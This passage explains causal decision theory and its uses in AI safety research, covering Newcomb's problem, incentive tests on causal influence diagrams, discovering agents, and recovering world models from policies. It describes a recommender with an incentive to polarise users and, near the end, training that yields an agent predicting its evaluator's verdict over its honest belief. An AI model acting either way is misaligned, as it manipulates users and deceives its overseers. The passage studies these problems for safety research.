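| Functional: intervene on the rule, logically | One box | One box | Cooperate |

MacDermott and colleagues also ask what data an agent would need. An evidential theorist can watch similar agents and record their acts and payoffs. A causal theorist needs an experiment that assigns acts at random, in a way the predictor can't foresee. If half the boxes were full, one-boxers would average $500,000 and two-boxers $501,000. An updateless causal theorist would instead assign rules at random before the prediction, and the averages would be $990,000 and $11,000. Both pairs of averages are therefore right, but for different experiments. The dispute is over which experiment most resembles the situation of a person standing in front of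 the boxes.

Nobody has described a suitable experiment for logical causation, even in principle, because nobody can change what a piece of code implies. MacDermott and colleagues regard this as an unsolved problem for functional decision theory. They suggest that conditioning on the rule would probably work as a substitute, since the two methods seem to disagree only in disputed cases such as the smoking lesion.

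### Randomising in front of a predictor

Suppose the agent one-boxes with probability p. The predictor reads p from the agent's rule and fills the box with the same probability, using a separate random draw. Intervening on the rule gives

EU(p) = 1,000,000p + 1,000(1 − p) = 1,000 + 999,000p

In Newcomb's problem, the best rule is to one-box with probability p = 1, which is worth $1 million. Intervening on the act doesn't change the probability that the box is full, which stays at p. With p = 0.5, one-boxing is therefore worth $500,000 and two-boxing $501,000. But an agent who always acts on this comparison will always two-box, so its rule is p = 0 and the predictor leaves the box empty.

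If the agent knows p, conditioning on the act gives the same answer as intervening on it, because the agent's draw and the predictor's draw are independent once the rule is fixed. The act is evidence about the box only if the agent is unsure of its own rule. Suppose the agent thinks p is equally likely to be 0.9 or 0.1. One-boxing raises the probability that p = 0.9 to 0.9, so the chance of a full box is 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82. After two-boxing, the chance is 0.18. The expected payoffs conditional on the act are therefore $820,000 for one-boxing and $181,000 for two-boxing.

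The original statement of Newcomb's problem includes a stipulation that the predictor leaves the box empty if they expect the agent to randomise. The table compares this with two other predictors, all of whom read the rule correctly:

| Probability of one-boxing | Box full with probability p | Box full if p is above 1/2 | Box empty for all randomisers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | $1,000 | $1,000 | $1,000 |
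| 0.51 | $510,490 | $1,000,490 | $490 |
| 0.99 | $990,010 | $1,000,010 | $10 |
| 1 | $1,000,000 | $1,000,000 | $1,000,000 |

If the predictor fills the box whenever one-boxing is more likely than not, the agent gains by randomising, as the leader did in the commitment game. It can get as close as it likes to $1,000,500 by choosing p just above one half. The stipulation removes this gain and makes randomising worse than openly taking both boxes.

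In the earlier examples, a single agent rarely needed to randomise because no other factor in the product depended on its rule. Here the factor for the box depends on it. For the first predictor, the payoff is still linear in p, so a pure rule is best. For the second, the payoff is not linear in p.

A modeller also has to specify whether the predictor can foresee the draw. A predictor who knows only that p = 0.5 will be right half the time, so the 99 percent figure can't apply to agents who toss coins. If the predictor can forecast the toss with 99 percent accuracy, the rule is worth 990,000p + 11,000(1 − p). MacDermott and colleagues model a randomised rule as a pure one that uses an observed source of randomness. To represent the more capable predictor, such a graph would need an arrow from that source to the prediction.

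### Probabilities for one's own options

Conditioning on an act seems to require a probability for it. By the usual definition, the probability of a full box given one-boxing is the probability of both divided by the probability of one-boxing. Spohn argued in 1977 that people don't have probabilities for acts they are free to choose. *Deliberation Does Crowd Out Prediction* (Levi 2007) defends a similar view that applies only to the options an agent is currently choosing between, so agents can still predict their own later choices and other people's.

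Spohn and Levi both argue that the probability of choosing each option would be useless to an agent deciding between them. The agent compares what would happen under each option, and that comparison doesn't use the probability of choosing it.

They also argue from betting, the traditional way to measure degrees of belief. Suppose an agent prefers two-boxing and can buy a bet that pays $100 if they take both boxes. The agent can guarantee a win, so they should be willing to pay any price up to $100. If betting rates measure probabilities, the agent is certain to two-box. One-boxing is then no longer a real possibility, and the agent has nothing left to decide. Levi concludes that principles of rational choice would never exclude any available option.

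In Spohn's version of the argument, no stable betting rate exists. Suppose act A is worth $10 and act B $12. A bet on A that costs $190 and pays $200 raises the value of A by $10, so the agent should take the bet and choose A. A bet on A that costs $1 and pays $2 raises it by only $1, so the agent should decline the bet and choose B. The agent accepts the bet with much worse odds because only the net gain matters.

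In *Does Practical Deliberation Crowd Out Self-Prediction?*, Rabinowicz rejects the step from betting rates to probabilities. Offering a bet on an act can change the act, so the bet may fail to measure a probability that nevertheless exists. In *Deliberation Welcomes Prediction*, Hájek rebuts many of the arguments for the Spohn–Levi view and suggests several theoretical uses for such probabilities. Replying to Rabinowicz, Levi accepts that an agent can have these probabilities without contradiction, as long as they don't help to determine expected values.

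Liu and Price (2019) argue in *Ramsey and Joyce on Deliberation and Prediction* that much of the disagreement is about words. James Joyce, a causal decision theorist, holds that agents need beliefs about their own decisions, but he calls these beliefs self-fulfilling and excludes them when evaluating acts. Frank Ramsey, who founded the betting approach, would have called the same states intentions. Liu and Price find that both sides let a deliberating agent disregard evidence about what it will probably do.

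This agreement doesn't settle Newcomb's problem. An agent can disregard evidence about which act is likely and still treat each possible act as evidence about the box. Rabinowicz notes that an evidential theorist could take the conditional probabilities as basic and leave the probabilities of the acts undefined. But enough conditional probabilities together determine the probabilities of the acts. Suppose the box is full for 99 percent of one-boxers and 1 percent of two-boxers, and that 99 percent of agents with full boxes and 1 percent of agents with empty boxes take one box. Then half of all agents are one-boxers.

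A randomised strategy is compatible with Levi's view if the agent chooses the rule and uses a device to determine the act. Then p describes one of the options, just as "a fair coin" describes one of the clinic's possible treatment rules, and is not a forecast of which rule the agent will choose. But if the agent reconsiders after seeing the coin land, they are making a new decision that p does not describe.

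### Whether a free choice is an intervention

Glymour and Meek proposed in *Conditioning and Intervening* (1994) that causal and evidential theorists could share the principle of maximising expected utility conditional on what one does. The two camps would still disagree about whether to condition on the act or on an intervention that brings it about. Stern explains in *Decision and Intervention* that this turns a dispute about rationality into one about causes, because causal theorists think that deciding is an intervention and evidential theorists think it isn't. Hitchcock develops the proposal in *Conditioning, intervening, and decision* and extends it to cases involving crystal balls and time travel.

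An intervention in this technical sense is a cause of the act that is independent of the act's other causes. Schwarz, in *Interventionist decision theory without interventions*, argues that a real choice need not have one. The agent's disposition might completely determine the act, and the predictor might be fallible only because they see the disposition imperfectly. No independent cause then affects the choice, though the agent still has to make it. Even if there is an independent cause, it might be a random electrical fluctuation in the agent's muscles, which the agent doesn't control.

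Stern accepts that agents in Newcomb's problem should be confident that they aren't intervening. A defender of two-boxing can reply that standards of rationality apply only to genuine choices, and that a genuine choice is an intervention. On this view, the agent should choose as if intervening, however unlikely an intervention is. The reply is consistent, but it makes the recommendation depend on a case the agent believes isn't actual.

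Stern and Schwarz identify another problem that arises when the agent is unsure of the true probabilities. In Stern's example, one forecaster gives an 80 percent chance of rain in New Orleans and, independently, an 80 percent chance of bad air in Shanghai. Another gives 40 percent for each. Someone who trusts them equally starts with a 60 percent probability of bad air. Rain in New Orleans makes the first forecaster twice as credible as the second and raises the probability of bad air to about 67 percent, though neither event affects the other. In the same way, an intervention can be evidence about a causally unrelated outcome if the agent's hypotheses assign different probabilities to the intervention.

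In earlier work, Stern suggested solving this problem by calculating the expected utility under each causal hypothesis and averaging the results, using the agent's probabilities from before the choice. Schwarz replies that this makes interventions unnecessary, because the agent can treat "the box is full" and "the box is empty" as two hypotheses, and two-boxing is worth $1,000 more under each.

In *The Chances of Choices*, Stern instead adds a condition on genuine choices. The agent must know the chance of choosing each option, or, in a stronger version, all the options must have equal chances. If every hypothesis gives the choice the same chance, making the choice can't favour one hypothesis over another. Choosing by tossing a fair coin meets both versions, which is one reason randomised experiments are clear examples of interventions. It is much less obvious that ordinary deliberation meets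 either.

Even a coin toss can be evidence about something it doesn't affect if the agent already knows one of the toss's effects. Stern describes a pregnant woman who learns from an oracle that her baby will be underweight. Suppose low birth weight has only two causes, smoking and a genetic condition that affects 10 percent of babies, and each always produces it. Given low weight, the chance of the condition is 10 percent if she smokes and 100 percent if she doesn't. Smoking would therefore be evidence against the condition, even though it doesn't affect the baby's genes. A standard influence diagram excludes this case, because an information link from the baby's weight to the decision would create a loop.

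In *Reversing 30 Years of Discussion*, Spohn now defends one-boxing on causal grounds. He separates the decision, a state of mind, from the act. If the decision causes both the act and the prediction, all the arrows are ordinary causal ones and the agent should decide to one-box. Spohn compares this with a case in which a scientist offers someone $10,000 for intending, by midnight, to drink an unpleasant toxin the next day. Someone who can commit to drinking it before midnight should do so, and then drink it. In Newcomb's problem, the agent must already have been committed to one-boxing when the predictor looked, and Spohn admits that this may be the weak part of the argument.

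Spohn also describes choosing a strategy as filling in the factors that Pearl's truncated factorisation omits. The acts then have probabilities, but the agent didn't need those probabilities to choose the strategy.

### What a blank decision node assumes

MacDermott and colleagues point out that their graphs are not influence diagrams, because their decision nodes have probability distributions. Leaving a decision node blank avoids the question of what such a distribution means for someone who is still deciding. It also fits Dawid's approach, which gives decisions no distribution and takes free choice as a basic notion that needs no definition.

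Leaving the node blank doesn't determine the distribution of outcomes under each act. Dawid gives the example of deciding whether to carry an umbrella, where the chance of rain is presumably the same either way. A causal theorist would treat the opaque box like the rain and use b for both acts. An evidential theorist would use 0.99 and 0.01. Both can leave the decision node blank, and they differ only in the arrows and the table for the prediction:

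| Arrow into the prediction | What the modeller assumes | Best choice |
|---|---|---|
| None from the act or its rule | The box is equally likely to be full under either act. | Take both boxes |
| From the act | The table gives a forecast for each act, whether or not the act affects the box. | Take one box |
| From the decision rule | The predictor responds to the rule, and the agent can still choose it. | Adopt a rule of one-boxing |

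An ordinary influence diagram can contain an arrow from the act to the prediction, because its arrows need not be causal. A causal influence diagram can't, since changing the act after the prediction wouldn't change what is in the box, so it favours two-boxing unless it has an arrow from the rule to the prediction. In this sense, leaving a node blank in a causal influence diagram means treating the agent's choice as an intervention on the act.

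To choose between these graphs in a real case, the modeller should find out what the predictor examined and when. A predictor might read a company's published policy or a program's source code, and the owner can change either before the prediction. But if the forecast came from records of past choices, a rule adopted today can change only later forecasts.

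## Inferring an agent's incentives and beliefs from its strategies

An observer can reason from an agent's choices to its goals and its beliefs about the world. This reverses the task of the predictor in Newcomb's problem, who studies an agent to forecast its choice. Since adopting a strategy is a stochastic intervention, the agent can affect only variables downstream of its decision in the graph. Experiments on the agent's surroundings can then show what its strategy depends on.

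### What a policy can change

Changing a policy can alter the distribution of the decision and its descendants, but not of any other variable. Summing the product of all the tables over the decision's descendants, beginning with those that have no children, removes their tables, because each conditional distribution sums to 1. Summing over the decision then removes the decision rule for the same reason, so the remaining product doesn't depend on the policy. In the clinic example, summing over recovery and then treatment leaves P(s), which is why the share of severe cases was the same under every rule.

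Probabilities conditional on a descendant can still change. Severe cases made up 86 percent of treated patients under the doctor's old habit but would make up 40 percent if a fair coin decided treatment. If other agents know about the new policy and respond, the analyst also has to include the descendants of their decisions.

### Four kinds of incentive

Everitt and colleagues use causal influence diagrams to predict the behaviour of AI systems that maximise an objective. One of their examples is a recommender that chooses which posts to show a user and earns a reward for clicks. The designers want it to show posts that match the user's interests, without changing the user's opinions to make clicks more predictable.

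In the graph, the user's original opinions affect a model of those opinions, and the recommender uses this model when choosing posts. The original opinions and the posts both affect the user's later opinions. Clicks depend on the posts and the later opinions.

Some of the tests below require the analyst to delete useless information links first. A link is useless if the observation is d-separated from the utilities downstream of the decision, given the decision and the agent's other observations. The recommender has no useless links.

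| Incentive | Question | Graph test | Variables that pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| Value of information | Could the agent do better if it saw X before deciding? | X is not a descendant of the decision, and a link from X to the decision would not be useless. | Original opinions, model of opinions |
| Response incentive | Does every optimal policy respond to changes in X? | A directed path runs from X to the decision, without useless links. | Original opinions, model of opinions |
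| Value of control | Could the agent do better if it chose X's mechanism? | A directed path runs from X to a utility, without useless links. | Everything except the posts |
| Instrumental control incentive | Would the agent use its decision to affect its utility through X? | A directed path runs from the decision through X to a utility. | Later opinions, clicks |

Value of control is broader than the instrumental control incentive because it doesn't depend on what the agent can influence. The recommender might earn more if its users had started with different opinions, but its choice of posts can't affect the opinions they started with.

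Everitt and colleagues prove that each test is sound and complete for diagrams with one decision. If a variable fails the test, it can't have the incentive, whatever the probabilities and utilities. Passing shows only that the variable has the incentive for some probabilities and utilities, so the analyst needs those of the system in question to tell whether it has the incentive there.

Suppose that 20 percent of users start with extreme opinions. Calm posts leave this share unchanged, and polarising posts raise it to 60 percent. The chances of a click are:

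| Posts | Moderate user | Extreme user |
|---|---|---|
| Calm | 0.5 | 0.6 |
| Polarising | 0.4 | 0.8 |

Calm posts have a click rate of 0.8 × 0.5 + 0.2 × 0.6 = 0.52, and polarising posts have a rate of 0.4 × 0.4 + 0.6 × 0.8 = 0.64, so the recommender chooses polarising posts. To check for an instrumental control incentive, the analyst calculates the click rate polarising posts would have if users held the opinions they would have had after seeing calm ones. This rate is 0.8 × 0.4 + 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.48. Changing users' opinions therefore adds 16 percentage points to the click rate of polarising posts, and without it the recommender would prefer calm posts.

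Everitt and colleagues suggest rewarding the recommender for predicted clicks instead, using a separate model of the user's original preferences. The posts still affect later opinions, but those opinions no longer affect the reward, so the recommender has no incentive to change them. In the example, calm posts now score higher, 0.52 to 0.48. The predictions must reflect the user's original preferences. One way to achieve this is to train the model on how many clicks each post would get if the user saw it on its own.

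The redesign removes the incentive to change opinions, but opinions may still change as a side effect. If 40 percent of users started with extreme opinions, predicted clicks would be higher for polarising posts (0.56 against 0.54). The recommender would show those posts and make opinions more extreme, although it would gain nothing from the change in opinions.

All of these tests except the one for value of information require causal arrows. For instance, if the barometer diagram has an arrow from the reading to the storm, it has no path from the storm to the sailor's decision, so the test would wrongly imply that the sailor has no reason to respond to storms.

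### Agents as systems that adapt

The incentive tests start from a graph whose decision and utility nodes are already labelled. In *Discovering Agents*, Kenton, Kumar and colleagues (2022) propose identifying these nodes by experiment. They define an agent as a system that would change its decision rule if its actions had different effects. A firm, for example, would change its prices if it learned that its customers had become more sensitive to them. A rock may be the right size to block a pipe, but it is not an agent because it wouldn't adapt if the pipe were wider.

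The main example is a mouse on the middle square of three. It chooses left or right, but the floor is icy, so it moves in the chosen direction with probability 0.75 and slips the other way with probability 0.25. The cheese is on the right with probability 0.9 and on the left with probability 0.1. A mouse that chooses right finds the cheese with probability 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.7, and one that chooses left finds it with probability 0.3. If an experimenter changes the probability that the cheese is on the right to 0.1, these two results swap, and a mouse that knows about the change will choose left.

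The experimenter has to intervene on mechanism variables before the mouse settles on a policy. To do this, the experimenter makes the same change in every trial, lets the mouse learn, and then records how often it goes each way. Moving the cheese in a single trial after the mouse has learned would not change its choice.

The test varies one mechanism at a time while holding the others fixed, and repeats this for different settings of the others, because in some settings the agent's behaviour doesn't reveal its goal. If the mouse slipped half the time, it would find the cheese half the time whichever way it chose, so it would have no reason to respond when the cheese moved.

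Two more experiments identify the decisions and utilities:

- **Decisions.** The experimenter stops the candidate variable from affecting anything, for example by placing the mouse on a random square whatever it chooses. A decision then no longer responds to the cheese's location, because the choice has no consequences.
- **Utilities.** The experimenter stops a variable from affecting anything further downstream. If the mouse's position no longer affects whether it gets the cheese, the mouse stops responding to changes in the ice, so position is only a means to an end. The mouse still responds to changes in how it gets cheese, because it values cheese for its own sake.

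Kenton and colleagues prove that this procedure finds the correct graph under five assumptions. Agents must respond optimally to every change and break ties in a fixed way. The experimenter must be able to impose any deterministic relationship between a variable and its parents. Only decisions may adapt for the sake of their consequences. The graph must connect each agent's decisions and utilities to each other but not to another agent's. If these assumptions fail, the procedure can mistake other variables for decisions.

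A thermostat shows how the test can mislead. If someone rewires the heater so that it cools the room, the thermostat will keep switching it on when the room is cold, so by this definition the thermostat is not an agent. But its designers would have built it differently if they had known about the change, so the thermostat together with its design process is an agent.

For most policies trained by reinforcement learning, the training process adapts to changes in the environment, but the finished policy is frozen and does not. An investigator who tested only the finished policy might conclude that it had no goal, even if training had made it very good at pursuing one. The investigator should therefore specify what the system includes and how much time it has to adapt. A frozen policy can still pass the test if it receives a description of the change as an input and adjusts its choices accordingly.

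### A guess that reveals a probability

An agent that adapts well also reveals information about its environment. Suppose an agent guesses whether X is 0 or 1 and earns 1 for a correct guess. An observer who can't see X wants to know t, the usual chance that X = 1. An experimenter forces X to 1 with probability q and otherwise leaves it alone, and the agent knows q. Then

P(X = 1) = q + (1 − q)t

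An optimal agent guesses 1 when this probability is above one half. If the agent switches from 0 to 1 at q = 0.375, then 0.375 + 0.625t = 0.5, so t = 0.2. If it guesses 1 without forcing, t is at least one half, and the experimenter can force X to 0 instead.

The observer can find the switching point by repeatedly testing the middle of the remaining range. Ten guesses are enough to locate it to within 0.001, provided the agent's guesses are consistent.

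If the agent is not quite optimal, the estimate is less precise. Regret is the amount by which a policy's expected utility falls short of the best possible. Here a wrong choice of guess has a regret equal to the gap between P(X = 1) and P(X = 0). An agent whose regret never exceeds δ can therefore switch anywhere that P(X = 1) is within δ/2 of one half. If t is really 0.2, the possible results are:

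| Maximum regret δ | Possible switching points | Resulting estimates of t |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.375 | 0.2 |
| 0.01 | 0.369 to 0.381 | 0.192 to 0.208 |
| 0.05 | 0.344 to 0.406 | 0.158 to 0.238 |
| 0.1 | 0.313 to 0.438 | 0.111 to 0.273 |

For small δ, the largest error is about 0.8δ.

### Recovering a causal model

Richens and Everitt (2024), in *Robust Agents Learn Causal World Models*, extend this method to whole causal networks. Their theorem concerns "local" interventions, which change a variable using only its own value, for example by fixing it, flipping it or adding a constant. The main assumptions are:

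- **No effect on the environment.** The decision affects the utility directly, but not through any other variable.
- **A need to adapt.** No single policy is optimal for every distribution of the environment.
- **A known utility function.** The observer knows how the agent's utility depends on its decision and on the environment.
- **A complete set of variables.** The model includes every common cause of its variables, although the agent need not observe them all.
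- **Low regret.** The agent's regret is at most δ under every mixture of local interventions, including those that hide some of its observations.

For almost all such diagrams, the agent's policies then determine an approximate causal model of everything that affects the utility. If δ = 0, the graph and its probabilities are exact. For small δ > 0, the errors in the probabilities grow in proportion to δ.

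The proof gives a bound for each switching experiment. Let Δ be how much better one option is than another when the experimenter forces the variables in its favour, and let Q be the same difference without forcing. Ignoring terms in δ², the error in the estimate of Q is at most

δ × (1 − Q/Δ)

In the guessing example, guessing 1 has an advantage of Δ = 1 when X is certain to be 1, and of Q = 0.2 − 0.8 = −0.6 otherwise. The error in Q is therefore at most 1.6δ. Since t = (1 + Q)/2, the error in t is half as large, or 0.8δ, as in the table.

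To recover a whole network, the observer starts with the variables that directly affect the utility and works back through their causes. Each experiment fixes enough other variables to leave one unknown probability. Errors can accumulate because later calculations use earlier estimates.

The theorem covers almost all diagrams, except for a few in which some causes never affect the best choice. For example, a variable might change how widely the outcomes vary but not their average. An agent that maximises expected utility would then ignore it, so its policies would reveal nothing about that variable.

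The barometer example shows how an agent's choices can reveal the direction of an arrow. Suppose an agent guesses whether a storm is coming in a computer simulation. An experimenter can jam the barometer's needle and can also force a storm with probability q. An agent that knows storms move the needle will ignore a jammed one. It will switch to guessing "storm" at q = 0.286 whether the needle is stuck on high or low, because the probability of a storm is then 0.286 + 0.714 × 0.3 = 0.5.

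With the needle stuck on low, an agent that relied on the diagram with the arrow from reading to storm would put the chance of a storm at 0.66 and guess "storm" even at q = 0. It would then be right 30 percent of the time instead of 70 percent, a regret of 0.4. The two diagrams fit ordinary weather records equally well, so a low-regret agent must have information about the arrow that those records don't contain.

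Regret can make weak arrows impossible to detect. If δ = 0.05, the estimate of t can be wrong by about 0.04, so the observer can't be sure of detecting a cause that raises t from 0.20 to 0.23. Richens and Everitt's method leaves out doubtful arrows and never adds a false one. They tested it on 1,000 randomly generated environments with two hidden variables, and it recovered the causal structure much more accurately than random guessing would, even from agents with fairly high regret.

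They also prove the converse, that anyone with an accurate causal model can calculate low-regret policies for every such intervention. The model and the full set of policies therefore contain equivalent information. An observer can learn much less from an agent's policy in one fixed environment.

### Decisions that affect the environment

The 2024 theorem doesn't apply to the clinic, because treatment affects recovery and recovery affects the utility. It would apply if the modeller removed recovery from the graph and defined the utility directly in terms of severity and treatment. But then the observer would need to know the recovery rates in advance, since the theorem assumes a known utility function.

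Ceriscioli and Mohan (2025), in *Agents Robust to Distribution Shifts Learn Causal World Models Even Under Mediation*, extend the result to agents whose actions affect their environment, such as a factory robot that moves around and uses tools. Their algorithm recovers causal knowledge from optimal policies and can use any causal knowledge the observer already has. They identify conditions under which an observer can recover the full causal model from one robust agent's policies, then use it to find optimal policies for other agents in the same environment.

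Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, vary the agent's goals instead of its environment. The agent sees the full state of the environment, and each goal is a sequence of up to n steps, or a choice between such sequences. The agent's success rate must be at least 1 − δ times the best possible rate for every goal. Its policy then determines P, the probability that a given action in one state leads to another, with an error of at most

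√(2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)))

For P = 0.2 and n = 101, the error is at most 0.06 if δ = 0.1 and 0.18 if δ = 0.9. With n = 1,001, the bound for δ = 0.9 falls to about 0.06. Even an agent that usually fails can therefore reveal an accurate model if its goals are long enough.

The proof uses goals that the agent can achieve in either of two incompatible ways, so its choice shows which way is more likely to succeed. Suppose a robot has to push a stiff door 100 times and can commit to making it open either at most k times or more than k times. If each push works with probability 0.2, an optimal robot switches from "more than k" to "at most k" at k = 20, so the switching point reveals the probability.

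Richens and colleagues also tested a simplified version of their method on agents in a random environment with 20 states and 5 actions. Every agent failed completely at some goals, so the theorem guaranteed nothing about these agents. The average error of the recovered model still fell as the agents learned to handle longer goals.

Agents that pursue only immediate outcomes don't need such a model. If an agent picks the action most likely to open a door at once, it would make the same choice whether the two actions' probabilities of success were 0.9 and 0.8 or 0.2 and 0.1. The guessing agent also makes only one choice at a time, but the experimenter knows the probability q and can measure t against it.

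An agent needs less causal knowledge to pursue many goals than to cope with many changes to its environment. If it can predict how storms and barometer readings change together, it can plan for any goal involving them without knowing which causes the other. It needs to know that only if something might interfere with one of them.

### When the agent's goal is unknown

The guessing example assumed the agent earns the same reward for either correct guess. Suppose it instead earns 2 for correctly guessing 0 and 1 for correctly guessing 1. It then switches when P(X = 1) reaches two thirds, so a switch at q = 0.375 means t is 0.467 instead of 0.2.

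The experimenter could distinguish the two cases by setting X entirely by lottery. The agent with equal rewards would switch when the probability that X = 1 reached one half, and the other agent would switch at two thirds. This works only if the agent believes the stated odds and responds optimally to them. Levine (2026) notes in *Math for AI Safety* that, without further assumptions, nobody can recover both an agent's goal and its model of the world from its behaviour, because many combinations would produce the same behaviour.

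*The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* examines this problem in training an AI system to report its beliefs, including beliefs about things its developers can't check. It defines a truthful answer as a correct one, and an honest answer as the one most probable according to the agent's own model. An evaluator who rewards answers that appear correct may produce an honest agent, or one that has learned to predict the evaluator's verdict.

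Suppose that during training nobody forces X, and the evaluator in the guessing game always sees it. An honest agent and an agent that predicts the evaluator's verdict both always guess 0. Later, the experimenter starts forcing X to 1 with probability q, but the evaluator sees only the value X would otherwise have had. The honest agent switches to guessing 1 at q = 0.375. The agent that predicts the verdict keeps guessing 0, because the verdict is still 1 only 20 percent of the time.

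The paper proves that training may produce the verdict-predicting agent even if the evaluator makes no mistakes during training. This can happen if the evaluator would make mistakes in other circumstances and the training method doesn't favour one optimally performing agent over another. If the evaluator makes mistakes during training and the agent can learn to predict them, every optimally performing agent is dishonest.

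The first result shows that dishonesty is possible but not how likely it is. It also does not cover training methods that use more than behaviour, such as those that examine the system's internal workings.

### Models in behaviour and models inside the system

The model recovered from a low-regret agent is close to the truth, but an agent with higher regret may be acting on a false belief. If t were really 0.3, an agent that switched at q = 0.375 would be acting as if t were 0.2. Just below that switching point, it would lose 0.125 per guess on average. Richens and colleagues show that their method recovers an agent's own model of the world, true or not, if the agent's choices are close to optimal according to that model.

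Recovering a model from a system's behaviour also doesn't show that the system contains one in any recognisable form. Suppose a programmer writes a lookup table that gives the guess 0 for every q below 0.375 and 1 for every q above it. An observer can calculate t = 0.2 from the table, but the program neither stores nor calculates an estimate of t. The information came from the programmer, who might have known t or found the best switching point by trial and error.

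Levine points out that the 2024 theorem does not establish how, or whether, an agent represents the recovered model internally. The theorem also assumes unlimited access to the agent's exact policy. In September 2026, Levine listed as an open problem how many experiments an observer would need if each revealed only one action, sampled at random from that policy.

Researchers have to look inside a system to find out whether it represents a model internally. Richens and Everitt describe a study of a language model that learned to predict legal moves in the board game Othello. Researchers found a representation of the board in its internal activity. When they edited this representation, the predicted moves changed to fit the new position, even for positions unlike any in the training data. Unlike a record of moves alone, this is evidence that the language model uses the representation.

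Looking inside a system can also uncover knowledge that is not evident from its behaviour. An agent with an accurate model of the world might plan so badly that it fails at most goals. Its choices would then reveal little about what it knows, but researchers might still find the model in its internal activity.
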